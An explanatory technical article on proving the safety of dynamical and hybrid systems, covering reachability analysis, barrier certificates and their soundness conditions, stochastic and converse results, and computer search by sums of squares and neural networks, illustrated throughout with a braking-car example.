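# Verifying the safety of dynamical systems with known models: barrier certificates, discrepancy functions and what they assume

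## The safety question and what it means to know the model

Verifying the safety of a dynamical system, such as a car, a drone, an engine controller or an insulin pump, means trying to prove from its equations of motion that it can never enter a condition its designers have ruled out. Unlike testing, which covers only the runs performed, such a proof covers every starting condition the designers allow. The field draws on control theory and on model checking, a technique from the 1980s for automatically proving facts about systems with discrete states, such as computer hardware. According to *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021), work on extending model checking to continuous motion grew in the 1990s, and tools that could handle nontrivial motion appeared in the early 2000s.

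There is a large literature on two ways of getting such a proof. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that defines a boundary no trajectory crosses. A discrepancy function bounds how far apart two trajectories can get, so that one simulation can cover all the starting states near its own. Both use the same few definitions. The earlier methods of both kinds generally work from equations written out in full, while some later ones use data from simulations or measurements instead, which requires extra assumptions.

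### States, trajectories and modes

A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For a car approaching a stopped obstacle, two numbers will do: the gap d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. A trajectory is the path those numbers follow over time. The equations of motion give the rate of change at each state:

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the state and u is the control input, such as a brake command. A controller is a rule u = k(x) that sets the input based on the state. Substituting this rule into the equation gives the closed-loop system dx/dt = f(x, k(x)), which has no free input, so the starting state alone determines what happens next.

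Wind, slopes and worn brake pads can change a vehicle's trajectory from the same starting state. Models usually include these effects as a disturbance w, assuming only that w stays inside a known bounded set W, with no assumption about how likely each value is. Each starting state then has many trajectories, one for each way w can vary over time, and a safety proof has to cover all of them.

The braking car is a convenient running example. Its brakes are fully on and slow it at 8 m/s², so

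d' = −v and v' = −8 until the car stops.

A gap below 2 m counts as unsafe, the same threshold that *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (Fan, Qi and Mitra, 2017) uses for a line of cars braking on a highway. From a speed of v m/s, the car takes v/8 seconds to stop and travels v²/16 metres. From 20 m/s, that is 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. So the car is safe exactly when its starting gap is at least 2 + v²/16 metres, or 27 m at 20 m/s. The car is a good check on methods meant for systems that can't be solved by hand, because its exact safety condition is known.

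Even this car needs different equations once its speed reaches zero, because v' = −8 would then send it backwards. A system that switches between modes, each with its own equations, is a hybrid system. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) describes such systems with equations, invariants, guards and resets. Each mode has an invariant, the set of states in which the system may stay in that mode. Each possible switch has a guard, the set of states from which it can happen, and a reset, which defines how the switch changes the state. For the car, the switch from "braking" to "stopped" has the guard v = 0 and a reset that changes nothing. Fan, Qi and Mitra's cars have a cruise mode and a brake mode, and a following car switches only after an uncertain reaction time. At 20 m/s, each second of that delay brings the car 20 m closer to a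 stopped obstacle.

Two measures of how f varies from state to state come up constantly, the Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. For the braking car its rows are (0, −1) and (0, 0), because the state affects the rates of change only through speed, and each extra 1 m/s closes the gap 1 m/s faster. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the braking car it is 1. Speeds of 20 and 21 m/s, for example, give rates of change that are also one unit apart. In *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan computed a Lipschitz constant of 2.9208 for a small damped electrical circuit.

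### Can any trajectory enter the unsafe set?

The verification problem has three inputs: a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time limit T, which may be infinite. The system is safe if no trajectory that begins in the starting set enters the unsafe set within time T. The reachable set is the set of all states the system can be in within time T, from any starting state. Safety therefore means that the reachable set and the unsafe set have no state in common.

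*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2022 survey by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, gives two reasons to accept a finite time limit: failures often show up early if they show up at all, and a model with drifting parameters may stop being valid over long periods. The infinite-time problem is also often harder to solve. The braking car example ends in 2.5 seconds, but a lane-keeping controller has no such natural end.

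A single failing test shows that a system is unsafe, but passing tests can't show that it is safe, because the starting states form a continuum and only finitely many can be tested. Suppose the car starts at 20 m/s with a gap anywhere between 26.9 and 36.9 m. Only gaps in the first 10 centimetres of that range are unsafe, so a hundred random tests have more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give a less artificial example, a hybrid system with three state variables and four modes, in which only 6 of 5,000 random simulations reached one particular mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

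Random sampling is the crudest way to test. In falsification, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the starting state to bring the trajectory closer to the unsafe set, though failing to find an unsafe trajectory does not prove that the system is safe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan say that industry has had more success with falsification than with verification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews many such search methods.

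For most classes of system, we cannot always verify safety by computing the reachable set exactly and checking it for unsafe states. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can take any system of the class and always return the right answer after finitely many steps. This is true even for some simple systems. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli divided the state space into regions with flat sides and let the state move at a constant velocity within each. The problem is already undecidable for such systems with three state variables. It can also be undecidable for nonlinear equations without switching. For linear equations without switching, over a finite time, Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that the problem is decidable provided Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, holds.

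Verification programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. A sequence of such sets over time is called a reachtube. If the reachtube misses the unsafe set, every trajectory does too. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain no reachable states. Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for an automated insulin controller. With one version of the controller, the analysis proved that a patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. With another, it could not establish the bound, which does not mean that the patient would exceed it.

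A method is sound if the model is safe whenever the method answers "safe". A program that always answers "don't know" is sound too, so we also want some assurance that the method will succeed when the system is safe. Borderline cases make this assurance hard to give.

Take the car at 20 m/s with starting gaps from 27 to 30 m. From 27 m it stops exactly 2 m short of the obstacle. Two metres is not below two metres, so the car is safe. But any reachtube with any thickness at all around that trajectory dips below 2 m, and making the tube thinner never cures this. If the gaps start at 28 m instead, there is a metre to spare, and a thin enough tube will clear the unsafe set. Duggirala and colleagues call a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, every state within distance ε of a reachable state is outside the unsafe set. They proved that their simulation-based method is relatively complete,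 meaning that it is sure to finish with the right answer if the system is unsafe or robustly safe. On a system that is safe with nothing to spare, it may run forever. (In practice their program gives up once it has subdivided the starting states down to 10⁻⁷, and reports that the system is not robust.)

Engineers lose very little by giving up on borderline cases, and the theoretical gain is large. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, point out that no controller can verify that a measured quantity is exactly zero, because that would mean checking infinitely many decimal places. A realistic controller tests whether the value lies within, say, 0.1 of its target. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a 1999 result by Fränzle that safety is decidable for robust systems on a closed and bounded state space, where "robust" means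 that the system is either unsafe or still safe under some small perturbation. The result depends on this definition, and the same survey lists other notions of robustness under which the problem stays undecidable.

More recent results follow the same pattern. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) notes that for many safety questions about polynomial differential equations, no algorithm can confirm all the true answers. It then proves that a search for proofs decides the robust questions that have a time limit. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) gives an exact decision on safety when a perturbation of a fixed size cannot change the answer. Abou El Wafa and Platzer drop the time limit but address reachability instead of safety. They show that every true robust statement that a hybrid system can reach some target has a proof.

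### Four levels of knowledge

All of this assumed that f was available. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) write in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that accurate models are often missing in practice, and that the ones engineers do have tend to be either simplified, and so incomplete, or too complex to use. We can distinguish four situations by what information a program can obtain about the system.

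In the best case, we have the system's full equations, which is what "known model" means. Besides simulating the system, a program can then bound f over a whole region, differentiate it, and check whether an inequality holds at all of infinitely many states. For example, d' = −v implies, without any sampling, that the gap never closes faster than 20 m/s at any speed up to 20 m/s. Barrier certificates in their original form need this kind of check. Careful simulation also benefits from having the equations. Duggirala and colleagues use a validated solver, which works from the equations and returns, for each time step, a region certain to contain the true trajectory.

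The next kind of model consists of equations plus a bounded error. Suppose the brakes deliver between 7 and 8 m/s², so that v' = −8 + w with w in W = [0, 1]. We can use the program to answer the same questions as before, now for every w in W. The worst-case stopping distance from 20 m/s is now 28.6 m, and the car needs a starting gap of 30.6 m. A safety proof about this model carries over to the real car if the model's reachable set encloses the real car's at every moment, a property called reachset conformance.

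The difficulty is finding W. Engineers usually fit a model by making its average error small, but this doesn't bound how far the real system may deviate, as Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) observe in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. They keep the fitted equations and choose uncertainty sets just large enough for the model to account for every measured run. For unmeasured runs, they bound only the probability that the model fails to cover them. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to a car's brake system on a test bench, including a hydraulic unit that they modelled as a black box from its inputs and outputs.

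With a black-box simulator there are no equations to inspect. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, define a simulator as a program that takes a mode, a starting state and a list of times, and returns the states at those times. One can run it as often as one likes from any allowed start, but the runs alone cannot establish anything about all the states in a region. Every method at this level must therefore add an assumption that connects the samples to the states in between. Samari and colleagues describe two common choices. If a Lipschitz constant is known, samples on a grid give a conclusion that is certain for a system without randomness, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten points per variable means 100 runs for the braking car and a million for a system with six variables. Independent random samples avoid the grid, but their conclusion holds only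 with some probability. The grid method also requires someone to supply the Lipschitz constant, and sampling a black box can only give a lower bound on it.

In many real systems, we know the model of some parts better than others. In the emergency braking system that the *DRYVR* paper describes, the logic that decides when to brake is fairly clean code that a program can analyse. The vehicle has hundreds of parameters, and its designers can simulate it but can hardly write a neat equation for it.

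The least information is available when we have only recorded data and can't run the system again from a chosen state. A program can still work out which equations could have produced the data, then bound what all of them might do. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (Alanwar, Koch and colleagues, 2021) does this for linear systems by computing a set of matrices that contains every model consistent with the measurements, including the true one, and pushing the starting states through the whole set. The result is guaranteed to enclose the reachable set, provided that the system is known to be linear and the noise has a known bound. Their extensions assume polynomial equations or a Lipschitz condition instead of linearity. Samari and colleagues add that, for some classes of system, a single recorded run is enough if it is varied enough to pass a rank test on the data. For the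 braking car, a log of one stop on a dry road determines the deceleration fairly well if we assume it is constant. Without that assumption, the log doesn't limit what the same car might do from 30 m/s or in the rain.

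## Barrier certificates: a boundary that trajectories cannot cross

A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that is positive at every unsafe state and zero or negative at every starting state. If B can't increase from zero to a positive value along any trajectory, then no trajectory gets from the starting set to the unsafe set. The states where B = 0 form the boundary.

Prajna and Jadbabaie proposed this way of verifying safety by analogy with Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable without solving its equations. For a system with a single mode, their 2004 theorem has three conditions:

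1. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
3. dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the state moves. By the chain rule it equals ∇B(x) · f(x), which is the sum of B's partial derivatives with respect to each state variable, each multiplied by that variable's rate of change. We can compute this at any state without solving the equations of motion, but we need to know f. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) gives this dependence on f as the reason for learning certificates from data when f isn't fully known.

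The proof idea is short. Suppose some trajectory did run from a starting state to an unsafe state. Along it, B would begin at or below zero and end above zero. Since B changes continuously, it would have to pass through zero on the way up, and condition 3 is meant to rule that out. (It doesn't quite, as we will see.)

Each condition concerns individual states, so there is no need to compute the reachable set, the set of states the system can visit. None of the conditions involves time, so the conclusion has no time limit. *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (Prajna, 2005) gives an example where this matters. The system is x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, and its starting set is a disc containing an equilibrium, a state at which the system stays put. Trajectories that start close to this equilibrium can stay near it for any length of time before moving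 away, so simulating up to a fixed time can't show what they all do afterwards. A polynomial B of degree four proves that no trajectory from the starting set reaches the unsafe disc.

### The braking car's barrier

For the car with its brakes fully on, take

B = v²/16 + 2 − d.

The stopping distance is v²/16, so d − v²/16 is the gap that will remain once the car has stopped. B is 2 minus this final gap, or the number of metres by which the car will end up too close. Braking as the model predicts doesn't change the final gap, so B should stay constant, and it does:

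dB/dt = (v/8)(−8) − (−v) = −v + v = 0.

The other two conditions also hold. If the gap is below 2 m, then 2 − d is positive and so is B. At 20 m/s, B = 27 − d, which is zero or negative for any gap of 27 m or more. So the car is safe if it starts with any of those gaps, which matches the answer we got by solving the equations. The proof also covers a start at exactly 27 m, where a reachtube of any thickness would overlap the unsafe set.

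### The 2004 theorem is unsound as printed

A function B can meet all three conditions even when the system is unsafe. Suppose a point moves along a line at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, starting somewhere in x ≤ −1, and the unsafe set is x ≥ 1. Every trajectory reaches the unsafe set. The function B = x³ is negative on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set. Its rate of change along a trajectory is 3x², which is zero at x = 0, the only place where B = 0.

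The proof fails because a function can increase through an instant at which its rate of change is zero. The problem extends beyond x³. If B is any differentiable function that is positive on the unsafe set and negative on the starting set, then B³ has the same signs, and its rate of change, 3B² · dB/dt, is zero wherever B = 0. The printed conditions would therefore "prove" almost any system safe.

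There are two standard repairs. The strict condition requires dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0. A trajectory on the boundary must then move inwards, so none can cross outwards. The everywhere condition keeps the non-strict inequality but requires dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state. B then never increases along a trajectory, so again none can cross outwards. This version is sound, and Prajna and Jadbabaie gave it in 2004 as an easier alternative to their main theorem.

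The car's barrier satisfies the everywhere condition but not the strict one, because its rate of change is exactly zero. If the car has a metre to spare, we can choose a barrier that strictly decreases while the car is braking. For gaps of at least 28 m at 20 m/s, B = v²/16 + 0.05v + 2 − d works, with dB/dt = −0.4. Once the car has stopped, its state no longer changes, so no function of the state can decrease.

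Prajna's thesis, defended in January 2005, uses the strict inequality and shows with the x³ example what can go wrong without it. It also gives a third repair, which keeps the non-strict condition on the boundary but requires that ∇B is never zero there and that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it has a Lipschitz constant near each state. The x³ example fails the gradient requirement because its gradient is zero at the crossing point. The car's B meets it because its gradient, (−1, v/8), is never zero.

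The Lipschitz requirement is also needed. With dx/dt = x^(1/3) and B = x, the equation has more than one solution starting from x = 0. One solution stays at 0 forever, while another leaves and reaches x = 1 after 1.5 seconds.

In 2018, Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues pointed out in *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems* that the original non-strict condition is unsound in degenerate cases, and that a later overview of verification methods had repeated the condition after it was corrected. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) uses the strict condition.

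### Why anyone would use the everywhere condition

The certificates that satisfy the everywhere condition form a convex set, so if B₁ and B₂ are both certificates, any weighted average of them is too. The average is positive on the unsafe set and non-positive on the starting set, and its rate of change is the average of two rates that are nowhere positive. The strict condition doesn't have this property, because an average of B₁ and B₂ can be zero at states where neither function is, and there the condition doesn't limit either rate of change. Convexity lets a program search for B directly with standard optimisation methods, which is the advantage of restricting B even far from the boundary, where its behaviour seems irrelevant.

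Other conditions lie in between. According to *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2022), it is enough that B doesn't increase in some open layer just outside the boundary. The x³ example fails this test because 3x² is positive immediately to the right of zero.

Another option, which Dai, Gan and colleagues (2013), in *Barrier Certificates Revisited*, credit to Kong and colleagues, is to require

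dB/dt ≤ λB

at every state, for some fixed number λ. B can then grow no faster than a quantity b with b' = λb. Such a quantity is b(0)e^(λt), which never becomes positive if it starts at or below zero. With a negative λ, B may rise while the state is well inside the boundary, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as B does. For a fixed λ the certificates still form a convex set, and λ = 0 gives back the everywhere condition. No λ rescues x³, because 3x² is larger than λx³ close to zero.

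Dai and colleagues replaced λB with a more general function of B. Sogokon and colleagues showed that all these conditions work by comparing B with the solution of a one-variable equation. Konda, Ames and Coogan, in *Characterizing Safety*, took the same approach and found that a condition over the whole domain removes the need for regularity assumptions about B, such as a non-zero gradient on the boundary.

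### Switches between modes

A hybrid system gets one function per mode. Each function has to satisfy the conditions only in its own mode's invariant, so it can often be simpler than a single function for the whole system. The functions must also satisfy a condition at each switch. If the system can jump from state x in mode i to state x′ in mode j, then Bᵢ(x) ≤ 0 must imply Bⱼ(x′) ≤ 0. Otherwise the system could cross the boundary by switching. To keep the set of certificates convex, Prajna and Jadbabaie replace this implication with Bⱼ(x′) ≤ σBᵢ(x), where σ is a non-negative constant chosen in advance. With σ = 1, the barrier value cannot rise at a switch.

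Suppose the car cruises at constant speed for up to one second before the brakes come on, and let s be the time elapsed so far. In the cruise mode we can use

B = v²/16 + v(1 − s) + 2 − d,

where the new term is the distance the car may still cover before braking. Its rate of change is −v + v = 0. When the brakes come on, the system switches to the braking barrier, which lacks the term v(1 − s). That term is never negative, so B can only fall or stay the same. When the car stops, the barrier becomes 2 − d, which has the same value as before because v = 0. At 20 m/s the starting condition is now d ≥ 25 + 20 + 2 = 47 m. This one proof covers every reaction time from zero to one second.

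Prajna reports that the method also worked on a model of a NASA life-support system with six modes and ten continuous state variables.

### Disturbances

If the equations include a disturbance w from a bounded set W, the condition on dB/dt must hold for every w in W. The guarantee then holds however fast w varies. For the car with uncertain brakes, where v' = −8 + w and w lies between 0 and 1, the old barrier fails because its rate of change is now vw/8, which is positive whenever the car is moving and w is above zero. Replacing v²/16 with v²/14, the stopping distance for the weakest brakes, gives a rate of v(w − 1)/7, which is never positive. The required gap at 20 m/s is again 30.6 m.

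This can be too conservative for disturbances that change slowly, such as an unknown constant parameter. Prajna and Jadbabaie suggest letting B depend on w as well as x, and adding a term to dB/dt for the change in w.

An example from Prajna's thesis shows how much the choice of condition can matter. A controller switches on when a system with three state variables moves too far from the origin and off when it returns. The aim is to prove that one of the variables never exceeds 5 in magnitude. When Prajna required B to decrease throughout each mode, the computer search proved this bound for disturbances of magnitude up to 0.005. After two further rounds, in which B had to decrease only on the boundary, the proof covered disturbances of magnitude up to 1.

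Sometimes there is no limit on a disturbance at each moment, only on its accumulated effect. A motor may be able to push hard for a short time, for instance, but have a limited supply of energy. We can often write such a limit as an integral constraint: for some function φ, the integral of φ(x, w) from time 0 to T is at least zero for every T. The certificate must then satisfy

dB/dt + σφ(x, w) ≤ 0

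for some constant σ ≥ 0, at all states and for all w. At moments when φ is negative, B is allowed to rise. Integrating over time, however, shows that B(T) is at most B(0) minus σ times the integral of φ, and therefore at most B(0). For a hybrid system, B must also not rise at a switch.

Prajna used this to prove that a certain design was impossible. The task was to steer a three-variable linear system with a relay from a small ball around (−2, 0, 0) to one around (2, 0, 0), while staying within 4 units of the origin. Any controller was allowed, including nonlinear and time-varying ones, as long as the accumulated energy of its output never exceeded that of its input. A barrier of degree four showed that no such controller can do this.

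### Random disturbances

Many models describe noise by a probability distribution that puts no bound on the noise's size. A worst-case proof is then usually impossible, because some sequence of disturbances, however unlikely, would push the system into the unsafe set. We can still try to show that the system is unlikely to enter that set.

*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) covers both cases, and Prajna's thesis gives the details. Suppose the state follows dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dw, where w is now a Wiener process, the standard model of continuous random motion. The state stays in a bounded region, and the process stops if it reaches the edge. The conditions on B are now:

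- B ≥ 0 everywhere in the region.
- B ≥ 1 on the unsafe set.
- B ≤ γ on the starting set.
- The expected value of B never increases.

With one state variable, the last condition is B'f + ½g²B'' ≤ 0. The second term accounts for noise, which raises the average of a function that curves upwards. If all four conditions hold, the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most γ.

To see why, imagine stopping the process as soon as it enters the unsafe set. If that happens with probability p, the average value of B is then at least p, because B is at least 1 on those runs and never negative on the others. The average started at γ or less and can't have increased, so p ≤ γ.

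For example, suppose a particle moves at random between 0 and 10, with f = 0 and g = 1, and stops at either end. Reaching 10 is unsafe. The function B = x/10 is linear, so its expected value stays constant. A particle that starts at x = 1 therefore reaches 10 with probability at most 0.1, and here the bound is exact.

The bound is usually loose. Prajna analysed a damped nonlinear spring with random forcing and computed bounds using polynomials of increasing degree. With a noise coefficient of 0.1, degree four gave a bound of 0.824 and degree ten gave 0.157. Most of the 0.824 therefore came from the limits of low-degree polynomials, and the true probability of reaching the unsafe set may be well below 0.157. These bounds also cover only what happens before the state leaves the region, so they don't count a run that leaves and later comes back into the unsafe set.

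Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2021), in *Safety of stochastic systems*, fix a probability p and look for the starting states from which the system reaches the unsafe set with probability above p. They compare this search to the hazard identification step of a risk assessment.

### Does every safe system have a certificate?

Safety alone does not guarantee that a barrier certificate exists, although several theorems guarantee one under extra assumptions. These are called converse theorems because they show that safety implies the existence of a barrier.

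*On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Rantzer, 2005) explains its main idea with a four-state system. State 1 is the start, state 4 is unsafe, and the possible moves are 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4. A barrier would give each state a number so that no move raises the number and state 4 has a higher number than state 1. No barrier exists here, because the path 1→2→4 leads from the start to the unsafe state. If we reverse the last move to 4→2, we can give state 4 the number 1 and the rest 0. By the duality theorem of linear programming, either suitable numbers exist or we can send a unit of flow from the start to the unsafe state, and that flow traces out an unsafe path.

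Prajna and Rantzer extended this argument to differential equations. They assume that f is continuously differentiable, that the region, the starting set and the unsafe set are all closed and bounded, and that some function decreases strictly along the motion everywhere in the region, as the braking car's speed does until the car stops. Under these assumptions, a system is safe exactly when it has a certificate of the everywhere kind. The last assumption fails for any region containing an equilibrium or a repeating cycle, although removing a small neighbourhood of an equilibrium from the region sometimes avoids the problem.

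Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, assumed robustness instead of requiring a decreasing function. In this theorem, a system is robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, it stays safe forever even when its rate of change is off by up to ε at every moment. Every robustly safe system has a certificate that satisfies the strict condition if f is smooth, the set of safe states is bounded, and the starting and unsafe sets don't touch, even at their edges.

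This notion of robustness requires more than some room around every trajectory. A car that stops a metre short of the unsafe set isn't robustly safe by Ratschan's definition, because a persistent error of a millimetre per second would eventually carry it across that metre. The car still has a certificate of the everywhere kind, so the conditions in these theorems are sufficient but not necessary.

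Without any such assumption, a safe system may have no certificate. Maghenem and Sanfelice constructed a safe system with smooth equations for which no continuous function of the state alone meets any of the usual barrier conditions. They then proved that if B may also depend on time, a barrier exists exactly when the system is safe, under mild conditions on f.

Programs usually search for polynomial barriers, which is a further restriction. Sogokon and colleagues give the example x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₁, where both variables start at or below zero and the unsafe set is x₁ > 0. The system is safe because neither variable can increase while both are at or below zero. But a polynomial barrier would have to be zero at all states with x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, where the starting set meets the edge of the unsafe set. A polynomial that is zero on half of a line is zero on all of it, so the barrier would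 also be zero where x₁ = 0 and x₂ > 0. From those states the system moves immediately into the unsafe set, so no single polynomial satisfies either the everywhere condition or the version with λB. Sogokon and colleagues instead use two functions, B₁ = x₁ and B₂ = x₂, and bound the growth of each by the value of the other. Neither can become positive while the other is at or below zero, although B₁ would not be a barrier on its own.

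## Finding a barrier certificate by computer

For the braking car, we could write down a barrier from the formula for its stopping distance. Most systems have no such formula, so a program has to search for B. Each barrier condition is an inequality that must hold at infinitely many states, so testing B at sampled states alone can't establish it. The search methods differ mainly in how they use samples or coefficients to show that the inequalities hold over a whole region.

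### Sums of squares

Prajna and Jadbabaie included a search method in their 2004 paper. It applies when f is polynomial and when polynomial inequalities describe the starting set, the unsafe set and the region of interest. Even then, deciding whether a polynomial is non-negative everywhere is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore use a stronger condition that is easier to check, which is that the polynomial must be a sum of squares of other polynomials. For example,

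2x² − 2xy + y² = x² + (x − y)²,

and the right-hand side is clearly never negative.

To find a decomposition like this, a program writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is the list of monomials up to half the polynomial's degree and Q is a symmetric matrix. In the example, z is (x, y) and Q has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is nonnegative whatever numbers we put into z. Finding a positive semidefinite matrix whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

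The barrier conditions only need to hold on parts of the state space, and multipliers let us enforce them only there. Suppose the starting set is where g(x) ≥ 0. If we find a sum of squares σ such that −B − σg is also a sum of squares, then −B ≥ σg everywhere. Since σg is non-negative on the starting set, B ≤ 0 there.

For the car, take all starting speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and all gaps of at least 27 m. These are the states where d − 27 ≥ 0 and v(20 − v) ≥ 0. With B = v²/16 + 2 − d as before,

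−B = (d − 27) + ⅛ · v(20 − v) + (5 − v/4)².

All three terms on the right are nonnegative at every starting state, so B ≤ 0 at every starting state. The multipliers are 1 and ⅛, and the remaining term is a single square.

The full search goes as follows:

1. Choose a degree for B, and write B as a sum of all monomials up to that degree with unknown coefficients.
2. Write the multipliers in the same way.
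3. Require three polynomials to be sums of squares: B − ε − σ₁g₁ for the unsafe set, −B − σ₂g₂ for the starting set, and −dB/dt − σ₃g₃ for the region of interest. The small positive constant ε makes B strictly positive on the unsafe set.
4. Solve the resulting semidefinite programme for all the coefficients at once.

Step 3 works because dB/dt = ∇B · f is a polynomial whenever B and f are polynomials, and it is linear in the unknown coefficients of B.

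If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares and the chosen degree may be too low. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, cite a theorem by Putinar which shows that, under a technical condition on how we describe a bounded region, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the region has a representation with multipliers like the one above. But the multipliers may need an extremely high degree, so in practice programs fix a low one.

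Higher degrees quickly increase the computation required. If B has degree 4 and f has degree 3, then dB/dt has degree 6 and z contains every monomial up to degree 3. Q then has 10 rows with two state variables, 286 with 10 variables, and 1,771 with 20, where it has about 1.6 million distinct entries. For a fixed degree, Q grows polynomially with the number of variables, so Prajna and Jadbabaie expected their method to scale better than many alternatives.

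The NASA life-support model was an early test of this. *Safety Verification of Controlled Advanced Life Support System Using Barrier Certificates* (2005) describes a subsystem that removes carbon dioxide from the air, and sets out to prove that carbon dioxide and oxygen concentrations never reach unacceptable values. The search needs a function of ten state variables for each of the six modes, and a condition for each possible switch between modes. According to the paper, this was the first use of sums of squares on a hybrid system with so many continuous variables.

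### Beyond convex conditions and polynomial equations

The search above uses the everywhere condition. We can relax it by requiring −dB/dt + λB − σ₃g₃ to be a sum of squares, where λ is any polynomial. This implies dB/dt ≤ λB, and the argument for a constant λ still works, so this version avoids the flaw in the printed 2004 theorem.

λ and B are now both unknown, so their product contains products of unknown coefficients. The problem is therefore no longer a semidefinite programme, and it is NP-hard in general. Prajna and Jadbabaie alternate between the two unknowns. They set λ to zero and search for B, then fix that B and search for λ, then fix that λ and search for a new B. Each step is an ordinary semidefinite programme, and at each step they try to prove safety for a larger set of disturbances. This method produced the earlier result for the controller that switches on and off, where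 the second step alone raised the largest disturbance covered from 0.005 to 0.625. The procedure can get stuck at a local optimum, so the final B may not be the best one.

Equations that aren't polynomial can sometimes be rewritten. A simple pendulum has θ' = ω and ω' = −sin θ. If we use s = sin θ and c = cos θ as state variables instead of θ, the equations become

s' = cω, c' = −sω, ω' = −s,

with the constraint s² + c² = 1. These are polynomial, at the cost of one extra variable. Another option is to replace f with a polynomial plus a bounded error, and treat the error as a disturbance. The proof then has to cover motions that the original system can't make, so it may fail even though the system is safe.

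### False certificates from rounding errors

Semidefinite programming solvers work with rounded numbers. Their results are usually accurate to around 10⁻⁸, but this accuracy is not guaranteed, as *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2023) points out.

The car example shows how a tiny numerical error can invalidate a proof. If we replace the multiplier ⅛ with an unknown number s, the expression that has to be a sum of squares is 25 − 20sv + (s − 1/16)v². At s = ⅛ this is (5 − v/4)². At any other s, however close, it is negative for some v, so a solver that returns 0.12500001 has not found a valid proof. If the car starts at least 28 m away, the constant term is 26 instead of 25, and any s between about 0.105 and 0.155 works.

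*Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach* (2009) describes the general problem. When Q has eigenvalues at or very near zero, rounding can make some of them slightly negative, so Q is no longer positive semidefinite. More precision often doesn't help, and in the car example 0.1250000000001 fails too.

In that example B is a valid certificate and only the proof is wrong, but rounding can also produce a B that isn't a certificate. Dai and colleagues ran SOSTOOLS, a standard sum-of-squares program, on an example with two variables. The output indicated a solution with no numerical errors, but when they plotted it, the motion crossed the supposed barrier into the region containing the unsafe set. In their experience, such errors become more likely as the matrix grows and the degree of B rises.

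*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* (2019) lists three remedies. The first is to calculate how much precision the solver needs for a trustworthy answer. The second is to solve the whole problem in exact arithmetic, which is feasible only for small problems. The third is to treat the numerical answer as a guess and check it symbolically. Dai and colleagues do this with a program called CADpsd, which decides exactly whether a polynomial is non-negative. They report that it takes a few seconds for polynomials of degree up to 6 with fewer than five variables. The ten-variable life-support model is well outside that range, and the general method CADpsd builds on takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

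Converting the coefficients to fractions before the check often helps. *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming* gives the example of turning 0.41667 into 5/12, and the same step would turn the car's 0.12500001 into ⅛. *Exact safety verification of hybrid systems using sums-of-squares representation* (2014) refines the numerical solution, then recovers fractions that satisfy the conditions exactly.

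### Training a neural network and checking it

B can be a neural network instead of a polynomial. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) introduced a way to train such networks and prove that they are valid, for both polynomial and non-polynomial equations. The method became part of the program FOSSIL. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes the program's second version, which can also train a controller alongside the certificate.

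FOSSIL repeats two steps. First, it trains the network on a finite set of sampled states, with a loss that penalises every sample where a barrier condition fails. Then a verifier searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, FOSSIL adds this counterexample to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, B is a certificate.

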